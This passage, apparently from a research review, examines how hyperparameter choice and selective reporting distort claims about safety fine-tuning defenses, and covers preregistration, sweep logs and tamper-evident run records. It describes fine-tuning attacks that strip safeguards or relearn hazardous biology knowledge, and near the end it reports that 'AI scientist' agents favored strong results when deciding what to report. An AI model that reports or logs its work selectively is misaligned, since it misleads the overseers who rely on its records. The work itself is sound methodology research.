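The experiments with LIMA and Alpaca-Longest show that a ranking can reverse, but they don't show how often this happens with safety methods. The two learning-rate tests mentioned earlier seem to conflict on this point. *AsFT* found that two rival defenses work only within a narrow range of learning rates, while *SPQR* found that the ranking stayed stable from 1e-6 to 1e-4.

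| | *AsFT* | *SPQR* |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Language models, mainly Llama-2-7B-Chat | Image generators, mainly Stable Diffusion |
| When the defense acts | During fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning |
| What the learning-rate test found | Two rivals fail outside a narrow band | The order of a few representative methods holds |
| Interest in the result | The team's own defense looks better | The benchmark's fixed learning rate looks justified |

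*AsFT* proposes a defense that penalizes weight changes away from the direction in which the original safety training moved the model. The paper compares it at different learning rates with SafeInstr, which adds safety examples to the training data, and BEA, which trains the model to behave safely whenever a hidden trigger is present. Harmful answers rose rapidly with SafeInstr and BEA outside a narrow range of learning rates, while AsFT kept them low over a wider range.

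If that is right, it casts doubt on the paper's main comparison, which used a learning rate of 5e-5 for every method. In the default test, one tenth of the training examples were harmful. The undefended model gave harmful answers 17.6% of the time, compared with 16.8% for SafeInstr, 16.4% for BEA and 4.0% for AsFT. SafeInstr and BEA hardly helped, as we would expect if 5e-5 is outside the range of learning rates that suits them.

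The learning-rate test also left out Safe LoRA, the strongest alternative in the default test at 5.6%. Across five proportions of harmful training data, from none to 20%, AsFT averaged 4.1% and Safe LoRA 6.8%. Nearly all of AsFT's safety advantage comes from the highest proportion, where it scored 6% and Safe LoRA 20%. Over the other four, Safe LoRA was marginally ahead, averaging 3.5% to AsFT's 3.6%. AsFT kept better accuracy on the training task throughout, so it may still be the better method overall.

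*SPQR* is a benchmark and does not introduce a new method. Two of its authors helped create STEREO, one of the eleven methods compared, but STEREO finished well behind the leader, RECE, so favoritism is not a serious worry. The team did have an interest in finding a stable ranking, because that would support its decision to fine-tune every model at one learning rate.

The test is narrower than the hundredfold range suggests, because it covered only some of the eleven methods and the team lists just one random seed for its experiments. The paper also describes its standard configuration as being in the middle of the tested range, but its list of settings gives the learning rate as 1e-4, the top of that range. The ranking could change at higher rates, which the experiment did not test.

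Other settings did change the ranking in *SPQR*, which compared training all the weights for 10 to 20 epochs with a LoRA run of 1 to 3 epochs. Of the eleven methods ranked for robustness, UCE came second after full training but seventh after the LoRA run, while SalUn went from a tie for third to first. The two procedures differ in both the weights they train and the length of training, so the results don't show which difference changed the ranking.

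Changing the fine-tuning data had a similar effect. After fine-tuning on general images, RECE scored 0.980 for robustness and a method called MACE scored 0.657, where higher is better. After fine-tuning on Arabic data, MACE scored 0.979 and RECE scored 0.605. The choice of dataset affected this ranking more than a hundredfold change in the learning rate did.

The two learning-rate findings are compatible because one is about how much protection a method gives and the other is about how the methods rank. If AsFT stays safe at extreme learning rates while SafeInstr and BEA fail, it could rank first at every rate, but its lead would still vary widely. A claim such as "our method cuts harmful answers by 12 points more than the rival" is therefore much more sensitive to the learning rate than "our method comes first".

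How much a narrow band of workable learning rates matters also depends on who controls the learning rate. SafeInstr and BEA are for a company that does the fine-tuning itself, so it can find a rate that works and keep to it. A narrow band makes such a defense inconvenient but still usable. The methods in *SPQR* have to survive fine-tuning by somebody else, who will choose a learning rate for reasons unrelated to safety. A narrow band would be a serious defect in these methods, so researchers should report results over the whole range that users are likely to try.

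## Choosing the headline configuration by a rule stated in advance

A team that reports results over a whole range of learning rates still has to put one number in its abstract. A selection rule is the stated criterion for choosing the headline configuration, the one that produced that number, from those the team tried. A team that writes down its rule before seeing any safety results can still tune as much as it likes, and gives up only the freedom to choose which result to feature after seeing them. In Gelman and Loken's notation, φ now stands for the whole procedure of searching and choosing, which stays the same whatever the data turn out to be.

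The rule has to be complete enough that a stranger with all the results would pick the same configuration. The team therefore has to state which configurations it will try, what counts as best and on which data, how it will break ties, and when it will discard a run as broken.

### Four rules applied to one grid

The choice of headline configuration from the invented grid of nine depends heavily on the rule. Suppose accuracy on the fine-tuning task, which the grid doesn't show, peaks at a learning rate of 3e-5 and 1,000 steps for both models. The compute figures below cover both models and assume the team reruns each configuration it reports with five new seeds.

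| Rule | Undefended / defended | Claim it suits | Training runs | Models to test for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration named beforehand (here 1e-5, 1,000 steps) | 45% / 20% | Fine-tuning can do harm | 10 | 10 |
| Best task performance, safety results unseen | 75% / 52% | Ordinary fine-tuning; one method against another | 28 | 10 |
| Best safety score on one prompt set, reported on another | about 10% / 6% | How safe a careful developer can keep a model | 28 | 28 |
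| Worst case over a stated range | 82% / 81% | Durability | 90 | 90 |

Naming a single configuration takes the least effort, and it is enough to show that fine-tuning can harm safety or to repeat somebody else's experiment. But a team can easily game this rule by running undisclosed pilot experiments and then naming the configuration that did best. It may not even need pilots, since anyone who knows the literature can guess that a safeguard is more likely to survive at a learning rate of 1e-5 than at 1e-4. A shared configuration can also make a comparison of methods unintentionally unfair, as with PiSSA and plain LoRA, whose best learning rates differed by a factor of ten.

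Choosing by task performance imitates how a company chooses when it fine-tunes a model for its own use. It also keeps most of the luck out of the safety score, because it favors runs that were lucky at the task rather than in safety. In the earlier example of nine equally good configurations, picking the lowest harmful-answer rate made the result look 7.4 points better than it was, on average. If the team picks by task score instead, and luck at the task has a correlation of 0.2 with luck in safety, the expected inflation is 0.2 × 7.4, or about 1.5 points. A team can still game the rule through its choice of task or search range, or by looking at the safety results before choosing between configurations with similar task scores.

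Choosing the configuration with the best safety score suits claims like the one Kim and colleagues made, that careful settings can avoid most of the harm. Reporting results on new prompts removes the luck due to the selection questions, but not the luck due to the seed. A worse problem is that the safest configuration in the grid is the one that trained least, and a model that has learned nothing is no use to its developer. The rule therefore needs to require a minimum task accuracy, such as 95% of the best. A team could still game that minimum, or pick a reporting set that nearly duplicates the selection set.

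A claim that a safeguard is durable needs to report the worst result across the attack settings tested. Developers can make that result look better by testing a narrow range, spacing the learning rates far apart or running few seeds. They can also exclude successful attacks by setting a strict limit on how much ability the attacked model may lose. Besides the compute it requires, this rule has the drawback of hiding partial protection, such as the safeguard's benefit at intermediate settings in the grid.

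### Tying safety to a capability goal

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* for choosing hyperparameter settings by task performance. People fine-tune a model for some task, and they normally choose settings by its performance on held-out data. Safety researchers often choose settings without a task in mind, which makes their results arbitrary and hard to compare.

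Their example is a pair of highly cited defenses, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA. SaLoRA tries to preserve the model's internal activations on safety prompts during training. SafeLoRA (the "Safe LoRA" of the *AsFT* comparison) edits the weights afterwards. It treats the weight difference between the model's aligned and unaligned versions as a guide to safety, and corrects any part of the fine-tuning update that departs too far from it. The experiments for the two methods differed in the layers trained, LoRA rank (the size of the added matrices), learning rate, number of epochs, harmful questions and judge. If one paper reports a lower harmful-answer rate, a reader can't tell which of these differences produced it.

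Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models, Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 and 8 billion, on five harmless datasets:

- Alpaca, the general instructions
- GSM8k, school maths problems
- ARC, multiple-choice school science
- Science10k, science questions with written reasoning
- BoolQ, true-or-false reading comprehension

The experiments used four LoRA settings: rank 16 or 64, applied either to two kinds of attention matrix or to all linear layers. Each run lasted five epochs, with a checkpoint saved after each epoch, so every pairing of model and dataset had 20 candidates. Alpaca has no right answers to score, so the capability rule could apply only to the other four datasets.

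For plain LoRA, they chose the most accurate checkpoint and reported its harmful-answer rate on 1,840 requests, as judged by a classifier called Llama Guard 3. For SafeLoRA, they chose once by accuracy and once by the lowest harmful-answer rate, so their results show two selection rules at work on the same runs. Some of the pairings (task accuracy / harmful-answer rate):

| Model and dataset | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
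|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8k | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama 8B, Science10k | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8k | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| Qwen 8B, Science10k | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

With Llama 8B on GSM8k, choosing the safest checkpoint lowers accuracy by 18 points and improves safety by less than one point. On Science10k, which method looks safer depends on the selection rule. SafeLoRA gives nearly twice as many harmful answers as plain LoRA when the checkpoint is chosen for accuracy, but slightly fewer when it is chosen for safety.

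SafeLoRA had a lower harmful-answer rate than plain LoRA in 15 of the 16 pairings when its checkpoint was chosen for safety, but in only 11 when it was chosen for accuracy. The second comparison is fairer because the table has no plain LoRA checkpoint chosen for safety. In the four pairings where this choice changed the result, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint's rate was less than 0.7 points below plain LoRA's. Luck could explain differences that small, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the safest of 20 candidates using the same questions they report results on.

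They didn't apply their principle to the learning rate, which they fixed at 2e-4 because a fine-tuning library's documentation recommends it. They also cut the batch size from 16 to 8 or 4 when a run wouldn't fit in memory, which doubled or quadrupled the number of steps over five epochs. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of the selection rule across ranks, layers and epochs, and that effect might well be larger in a sweep that included learning rates.

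The capability rule also needs a tie-break. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on harmless instructions and counted how often a classifier flagged its Korean answers to harmful requests. They then halved and doubled the learning rate and the number of epochs, with one run for each setting. Halving the epochs gave the lowest task score (5.67 out of 7) and the largest rise in flagged answers (21.0 points), so the capability rule would exclude that result. But three other configurations scored between 5.94 and 5.97, and their flagged answers rose by 11.3, 14.1 and 16.5 points. Without a tie-break, a team could choose among these three and change its headline figure by 5.2 points.

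The original model scored 6.32 on the same scale, higher than any fine-tuned version, so by a strict capability standard none of these runs was worth doing. In a separate experiment, Nikkumbh and colleagues trained the model to summarize news. Its summaries improved, and flagged Korean answers rose by only 4.5 points.

### Incoherent answers scored as unsafe

The most accurate checkpoint may be one that can no longer hold a conversation. ARC and BoolQ require single-letter or single-word answers, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on them answered harmful requests the same way. One model replied "FALSE" when asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard scored the reply as unsafe.

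The most accurate Qwen 4B checkpoint trained on ARC had a harmful-answer rate of 48.7%, against 27.0% before fine-tuning. Much of that increase probably comes from answers that are stray letters rather than dangerous advice. SafeLoRA reduced the rate to 5.8% at its most accurate checkpoint, its largest improvement anywhere, but it also made the answers more coherent. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from the model returning to answers that the classifier can read.

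Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model (GPT-2 in their case), and gibberish usually scores high. As part of its selection rule, a team could set a perplexity limit in advance and disqualify any checkpoint that exceeds it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the fine-tuning task, so that a model trained on multiple-choice questions is tested on multiple-choice safety questions.

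The rule should also name the judge and the prompts, because both can change the result. After training on GSM8k, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Nikkumbh and colleagues had native Korean speakers read a sample of Tiny Aya's answers without knowing which model wrote them. Three readers from outside the team confirmed that harmful answers had increased, but the increase they found was only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier indicated.

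### Preregistration and registered reports

Readers can rely on a rule stated in advance only if they can check when the team stated it. In preregistration, researchers upload their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan to a public registry, such as OSF or AsPredicted, which timestamps the document. In a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan before the experiments begin, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) warns that people use "preregistration" for both.

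In psychology, about 96% of traditional articles reported statistically significant results, compared with 44% of the hypothesis tests in registered reports. The difference may partly reflect which hypotheses researchers choose to submit.

Machine learning has tried registered reports on a small scale. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, describes a 2021 NeurIPS workshop to which researchers submitted papers without results, running their experiments only after acceptance. The proceedings of a 2020 pilot, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers besides the preface, while dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* lists three papers for the 2021 workshop. The format is workable, but it was not widely adopted. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI venues still did not require preregistration.

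Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, designed a lighter form of preregistration that doesn't restrict tuning. Before training, researchers fill in a form about their question, data, metrics and baselines. After tuning and before testing, they record the final model, its hyperparameters and seed, any changes of plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data. A safety team could use the form to record its selection rule before training and the chosen configuration before the safety test.

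Hofman and colleagues tried the forms on six PhD students in machine learning, who had 90 minutes to build a model predicting depression in teenagers. Five of the six saw benefits. But when asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three described steps that would reuse the test data, which the procedure is meant to prevent. The study was tiny, but it suggests that filling in a form doesn't ensure that researchers understand why it exists.

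Preregistration allows changes if researchers disclose them. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers registered forecasts of how the model GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave in real use. They revised the forecasts after the model's release, but registered the new version the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found an error in the registered estimates for a baseline method and disclosed that correcting it made the baseline stronger.

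Michelle Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (June 2026) offers a template for studies that treat language models as experimental subjects. Researchers register the exact model version, settings and prompts, declare that data collection hasn't begun, and disclose their pilot tests. If they plan to test a range of settings, they list the whole range and the method for combining the results, such as a worst-case summary, and later report everything. A fine-tuning team could register a hyperparameter sweep in the same way.

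To show the need for preregistration, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Horton and colleagues had argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search through many versions without disclosing it. Fine-tuning runs cost more, which discourages large searches but also makes skeptical readers less likely to repeat the runs.

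A dishonest team could still try many configurations, preregister the best one and lie about its pilot runs, though a complete log of runs would make the lie harder to sustain. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) reports that preregistration adds little work, while *Reproducibility* acknowledges that it can add stress and lengthen projects.

### When nobody knows the right settings yet

A more serious objection is that researchers often can't name a sensible learning rate until they have tried several. Bell and Kampman accept that hyperparameter search is exploratory and hard to predict, and suggest two ways to deal with this.

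Researchers can register how they will search for hyperparameters instead of registering the final values. A fine-tuning team might write: "For each method, we will draw 20 learning rates at random between 1e-6 and 1e-3, evenly on a logarithmic scale. We will train for three epochs, keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation error, retrain that configuration with five new seeds, and only then test for safety." The team can still tune the learning rate, but it cannot choose which safety result becomes the headline.

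Alternatively, researchers can explore first and then confirm the finding with fresh runs, keeping the two clearly apart, as Nikkumbh and colleagues did. After a first run with seed 42, they registered three predictions and tested them on seeds 1 and 2. All three held. The classifier flagged 5.2% of the original model's Korean answers, 19.2% after the exploratory run, and 15.5% and 18.9% after the runs with the new seeds.

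They also published their failed checks and labeled most of their other analyses exploratory. They used one human reader's marks even though these arrived in a form the registration had ruled out, but they disclosed this and treated that reading as exploratory. The confirmation is narrow, though, because it used the same learning rate and harmful requests as before.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter test in which researchers register the experiment, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on two tasks in which any positive finding would be false. One task was to detect AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. When a combination produced a false finding on one model, the finding disappeared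 on the next model about 73% of the time in both tasks. In a preregistered test on a new model, six of seven false findings disappeared.

Some of those findings may have been due to chance. In the other task, models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days. Thomas and colleagues counted any result of 53% or more for the second day as false. A model that guessed at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time.

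Moon and colleagues found that the best fine-tuning settings change from one model to the next, so a result can fail to carry over even without selective reporting. A team that waits for a new model should therefore repeat its whole registered search on that model instead of reusing the old learning rate.

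## Disclosing every configuration and releasing the sweep log

A selection rule tells readers how a team picked its headline configuration, but they can't check the choice without knowing what the team picked from. Full disclosure therefore covers:

- the range and spacing of values for each setting the team varied, and the values it held fixed
- the number of training runs the team launched, including pilot runs
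- the selection rule, and when the team adopted it
- the data behind the selection, and whether the reported result comes from the same data
- every run that failed or that the team abandoned, with the reason
- the seeds, and whether each number is a single run, an average or the best of several
- the tuning that each baseline received, in the same detail

Dodge and colleagues included several of these items in the checklist they published with their tuning curves. The number of runs is probably the hardest item for outsiders to reconstruct. Dodge and colleagues tried to reconstruct it for BiDAF, a well-known question-answering model whose developers had not described how they tuned it. With random search, the expected best score matched the published one after about 55 runs and 18 days of GPU time. The developers may have searched that long, or they may have used their experience to find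 good settings quickly.

The log needs to give a reason for each failed run, because a team that restarts "broken" runs could also discard unwelcome results. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a set of experiments on whether a Claude model adopts false claims, gives a good example. Two of its studies stopped after repeated connection failures. The researchers closed both runs, diagnosed the fault outside the experiment, registered replacement runs with new seeds, and excluded every trial in the failed runs from the results.

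The team with the invented grid could cover the whole list in one paragraph. Suppose it chose its configuration by task accuracy (the pilots, reruns and test sizes below are also invented):

> We launched 36 training runs. Seven were pilots. We used four of them to choose the strength of the safeguard, testing on 100 harmful requests that we did not use again, and three to try a learning rate of 1e-3, which we dropped because the training error diverged. The main sweep tested learning rates of 1e-5, 3e-5 and 1e-4 at 100, 300 and 1,000 steps. We ran each of these nine configurations once for the undefended model and once for the defended model (18 runs, seed 1). All runs used a batch size of 16 and a cosine schedule. One run crashed when a disk filled up, and we restarted it with the same configuration and seed. Before scoring any model from the main sweep for safety, we chose the configuration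 with the highest accuracy on 500 held-out examples of the fine-tuning task, which was 3e-5 and 1,000 steps for both models. We retrained both models at that configuration with seeds 2 to 6 (10 runs) and tested them on 400 new harmful requests. The undefended model answered 74% on average (range 70% to 78%) and the defended model 53% (47% to 58%). Across the main sweep, the safeguard lowered the rate by 1 to 40 points, with a median of 17. The highest rate was 82% without the safeguard and 81% with it. The sweep log lists all 36 runs.

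The abstract could then report that the safeguard cut harmful answers from 74% to 53% at the configuration with the best task accuracy, but made almost no difference in the worst case.

### From a list of settings to a multiverse analysis

The minimum disclosure is a list of final settings. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a thorough list in its appendix, with 18 entries including a learning rate of 1e-4, one epoch, an effective batch size of 10 and seed 55. Such a list helps another team repeat the run, but it doesn't show how the researchers chose the values.

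*Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which adds a safety constraint to ordinary fine-tuning, discloses more about the three settings specific to its method. It lists five values for one setting, four for another and two for the third, reports the results, and names the combination the researchers used everywhere else. They varied one setting at a time, so the results cover only 9 of the 40 possible combinations. A search like this can miss interactions such as the one in the invented grid, where extra steps matter much more at a low learning rate than at a high one.

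Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, print results for every method at every learning rate they tested. They attacked protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training them to relearn hazardous biology. These are three of the rows, with accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions after the attack and the average number of training steps in brackets:

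| Method | Before attack | 1e-6 | 5e-6 | 8e-6 | 1e-5 | 3e-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% (510) | 60.9% (126) | 62.0% (76) | 63.8% (66) | 61.8% (66) |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% (510) | 62.9% (40) | 61.6% (30) | 62.7% (30) | 65.0% (33) |
| ELM, a method for making a model forget | 20.4% | 60.7% (120) | 63.5% (33) | 63.4% (30) | 62.1% (23) | 67.1% (20) |

A team that had tested TAR only at a learning rate of 1e-6 could have reported that 510 steps of training raised accuracy by less than two points. At 5e-6, about 126 steps were enough to raise it to 61%. TAR may have withstood the slowest attack, at 1e-6, mainly because the attack ended too soon. The learning rate times the number of steps is between 0.0006 and 0.0007 at 5e-6, 8e-6 and 1e-5, but only 0.0005 at 1e-6. Nobody could have worked this out from results at a single learning rate.

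Rosati also led the team that developed RepNoise, so this table includes failures of the lead author's own earlier method. The table gives the spread for each entry. For one method not shown in the rows above, the attack at 5e-6 took 223 steps on average with a spread of 248, so a single result would have meant very little.

A grid like this shows what happened at the settings a team ran. A multiverse analysis aims to cover every defensible choice and describe how the result varies across them. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) defines such an analysis by a search space, the set of reasonable choices, and an evaluation function, the quantity the claim is about. For a safeguard, the search space could include the dataset and the judge as well as the learning rate, and the evaluation function could be the gap in harmful-answer rates between the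 undefended and defended models.

Running every combination would take too long, so they explore the space in batches:

1. Train models at a first set of points spread evenly over the search space.
2. Fit a statistical model (a Gaussian process) that predicts the result at every untried point and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Train the next batch at the points that would most reduce the total uncertainty.
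4. Repeat until the evidence is strong enough to answer the question.

An ordinary hyperparameter search concentrates on the settings that seem likely to give the best result, so it provides little information about the rest of the space.

Bell and colleagues applied multiverse analysis to the dispute over whether Adam does worse than the simpler SGD with momentum at image recognition. Cooper and colleagues had made the difference disappear by tuning the small constant in Adam's formula. Bell and colleagues point out that one such counterexample refutes a universal claim but doesn't show which optimizer is usually better. In their multiverse, SGD did better across a broad middle band of learning rates and Adam did better above and below it, though the evidence at the highest rates was limited. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the result, and the small constant explained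 almost none. They conclude that the choice of optimizer may matter little once the learning rate is right.

Their second study, on batch size, shows how to report unusable runs. Of 224 training runs, 9 failed to converge and 115 did not reach 99% accuracy on the training data, leaving 100 for the main analysis. The researchers excluded runs based on training accuracy but analyzed test accuracy, so they could not drop a run because of an unwelcome test result.

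In a smaller example, they tuned two settings of a program that classifies breast tumors. An ordinary search found one small region of good settings, while the exploratory search showed it was part of a long plateau. When they randomly assigned the patients to two artificial groups, the difference in outcomes between the groups varied along the plateau, even though overall accuracy did not. Safety could vary similarly among configurations that perform a task equally well, and a team that publishes only its best run would not detect this.

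### What conferences ask authors to disclose

The 2026 NeurIPS checklist asks whether a paper specifies all training and test details, such as "hyperparameters, how they were chosen". Authors answer yes, no or N/A and add a sentence or two of justification. A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. The guidelines also say that authors should explain how they selected hyperparameters in the paper or its supplement. Under a separate question on computing resources, authors should disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, such as for "preliminary or failed experiments". A team can answer that question honestly without saying how many runs it made.

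ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system for the main language processing conferences, asks authors, "Did you discuss the experimental setup, including hyperparameter search and best-found hyperparameter values?" It tells them to report the results of manual and automatic searches "even if they were stopped early or didn't lead to your best results". It also asks them to name the dataset they used for tuning and state whether each result is a maximum, a mean or a single run.

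This guidance is fairly demanding, but the question is loose enough that authors could answer "yes" after giving only their final values and one sentence about tuning. An older ACL checklist, based on the one by Dodge and colleagues, had separate items for the bounds of each hyperparameter, the number of search trials, and the method and criterion of selection. *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist that may have the strictest current wording. That checklist asks for the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter while developing the paper, along with the criterion for the final choice. Neither NeurIPS nor ACL Rolling Review asks how much tuning each baseline received.

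Before the older ACL checklist existed, authors disclosed their final settings much more often than their searches. Dodge and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing, and found:

| Item | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| At least some of the best hyperparameter values | 74% |
| Search strategy | 14% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Search bounds | 8% |

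Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, later analyzed 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors reported 8 of 10 comparable items more often than in the hand-checked papers from 2018. But the later figures are self-reported, and they barely changed between conferences. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item fell below this trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those authors ticked every box without checking. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of authors said their code was available, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked.

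In the same data, authors answered "N/A" to every hyperparameter question in 22% of submissions. Some had trained no models, but others explained that they had taken their settings from earlier work. A checklist that allows this answer misses copied settings, which Lee and colleagues found to be common in LoRA research.

Reporting was no better in a more recent study of a neighboring field. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) found that papers reported the ranges they had searched far less often than their aggregated results, and that only 62 of 168 papers provided any code, data or similar material. None of these counts covers safety fine-tuning.

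Publishing checklist answers should make authors more careful. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), an AI agent compares the submitted code and data with the authors' checklist answers, drafts questions about discrepancies and lists the results it could not verify. Such an audit can catch a wrong learning rate, but not a run that the authors left out of both the code and the checklist.

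### The fields of a sweep log

A disclosure paragraph summarizes a search, and a sweep log records it in a form that a program can read, with one row for every run the team launched. A row for the defended model in the invented grid might contain:

| Field | Example | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Run number and purpose | 19, main sweep | Count the runs and separate the pilots |
| Model | Defended | Compare the tuning each model received |
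| Configuration | 3e-5, 300 steps, batch size 16, cosine | Rebuild the grid |
| Seed | 1 | Separate chance from the effect of the configuration |
| Code and data versions | Commit number, hash of the training file | Notice a change partway through the sweep |
| Status and reason | Finished | Find failed and abandoned runs |
| Task accuracy | 71% on 500 held-out examples | Apply the selection rule again |
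| Safety result | 60 of 400 requests answered | Recompute the rate and its margin of error |
| Times of training and safety test | 3 March, 10:02; 9 March, 14:30 | Check that the choice came before the safety test |

Experiment trackers such as TensorBoard, MLflow and Weights & Biases collect much of this automatically. The training program passes its settings to the tracker at the start and sends it measurements during the run. The team can then export the stored runs as a table. The team usually has to add its reasons for stopping a run itself, along with the safety results, which come from a separate test after training.

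With such a table, readers can apply the stated rule and check whether it gives the headline configuration. They can also apply a different rule, calculate the median and the worst case, or draw a tuning curve. If the log includes the score for each harmful request, they can correct for luck in the test questions.

Which runs the log includes matters more than how many fields it has. *Position* (2026) proposes strengthening the verification of machine learning results by having authors submit logs of every experiment behind a claim in their paper. Reviewers would then compare the logs with the printed numbers to confirm that a real run produced the headline result. But a team that tried twelve configurations and wrote about one would only have to submit the log for that one.

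### Deleted runs and runs made elsewhere

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, point out that authors control their own trackers. Authors decide what to log and which runs to share, and they can edit the records first. A team could delete eleven runs and export a table showing only the remaining one, or do its exploratory runs on another machine with the tracker off.

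Logs also disappear by accident. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) discloses a gap in the log of one of its long training runs, which Weights & Biases no longer returned and whose local copy was also missing. After step 19,000, only 74 measurements survived, in fragments of other logs, and the longest stretch without any was more than 8,000 steps. The paper's published ledger records how good the surviving evidence is for every experiment and gives the seed only where it could be recovered. The ledger stores shared settings separately so that an incomplete old row can't silently take on a value from a newer run.

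A run manifest, which lists every run with its status and the location or hash of its files, makes missing runs easier to notice. The manifest for *SARC-DQ* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle defective data, includes an invalid first wave of runs and a run that hit its spending limit, with the reasons. A program copies each number in the paper from a results file, and each number is linked to a version of the code and a configuration, so nobody can mistype a result or quietly round it in a favorable direction. If a team plans 18 runs and publishes a manifest listing all of them before the sweep begins, readers can easily see when one is missing.

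Append-only records protect against later editing. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry i = H(content of entry i, hash of entry i − 1)

Anyone who changes or removes an old entry then has to recompute every later hash. The team could still rebuild the whole chain in an afternoon, so someone outside the team needs to hold a dated copy of the latest hash.

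Keita and Homan built K-Veritas, a tool that works with such an outside party. The researcher adds a short prefix to the usual training command. The tool records the code, printed output, results and hardware activity, and sends a single hash of it all to a separate service, which signs it with a key the researcher never sees. The service also counts every run made under the tool, including failed and interrupted ones. One public record, for a small Llama 2 model that trained for 2 hours and 23 minutes, lists one run in total, with none failed or interrupted.

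The count matters for selective reporting because a signature on a single run proves only that the run took place. Keita and Homan are promoting their own system, but they acknowledge that it can't detect runs made entirely outside it and that someone who controls the computer's operating system can feed it false readings. No log can prove that a team ran nothing else. Still, these measures make concealment more deliberate, since a team has to move its exploratory runs elsewhere rather than merely forget to mention them.

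### Sweeps run by AI agents

AI agents can now propose a change to a training program, run it, read the score and try again, often for hundreds of trials. Luck inflates the best score more as the number of trials grows. The top score among nine equally good configurations exceeds their true value by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the top score among 1,000 by about 3.2. But the software an agent works through can record every trial automatically, so keeping a complete log takes little more effort than keeping a partial one.

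Two such projects have released detailed logs, though neither concerns safety fine-tuning. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), the agents share an append-only table with one row for each trial they submitted. Each row gives the proposing agent's role, its hypothesis, the earlier trial it built on, and the trial's status, score, running time and change from the previous best score. Readers can follow the whole search, including trials that did not lead to the final recipe. The release leaves out each trial's code and full printed output, so readers can't trace every score back to its source.

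*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) comes with 60 main trial ledgers, further ledgers for validation runs, and a manifest that indexes them. The team archived a fixed version on Zenodo, a public repository for research data. Each trial is classed as kept, discarded or failed. The paper discloses that one group of trials has no ledger because none of them was valid. The ledgers for one side experiment are in a different version of the archive, and this release also lacks the raw output files.

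The software between an agent and its tools should do the logging, rather than the agent itself. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found that "AI scientist" systems favored experiments with strong test results when deciding what to report, and a system that does this might also log selectively. Keita and Homan argue that telling an agent to log its own actions isn't enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip an entry. In their design, the software writes each entry before the action takes effect. When several agents work together, each entry also names the agent responsible, so a team can't hide one agent's trials under another's name.

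Training can also discourage agents from selective reporting. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) forbids agents that repeat published experiments from choosing seeds or stopping points after seeing the results, or from handicapping a baseline. If an agent's write-up mentions three seeds but its files contain ten, the agent loses half of its marks for the write-up. This penalty works only if the files are complete.

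### Pilot runs, effort and misuse

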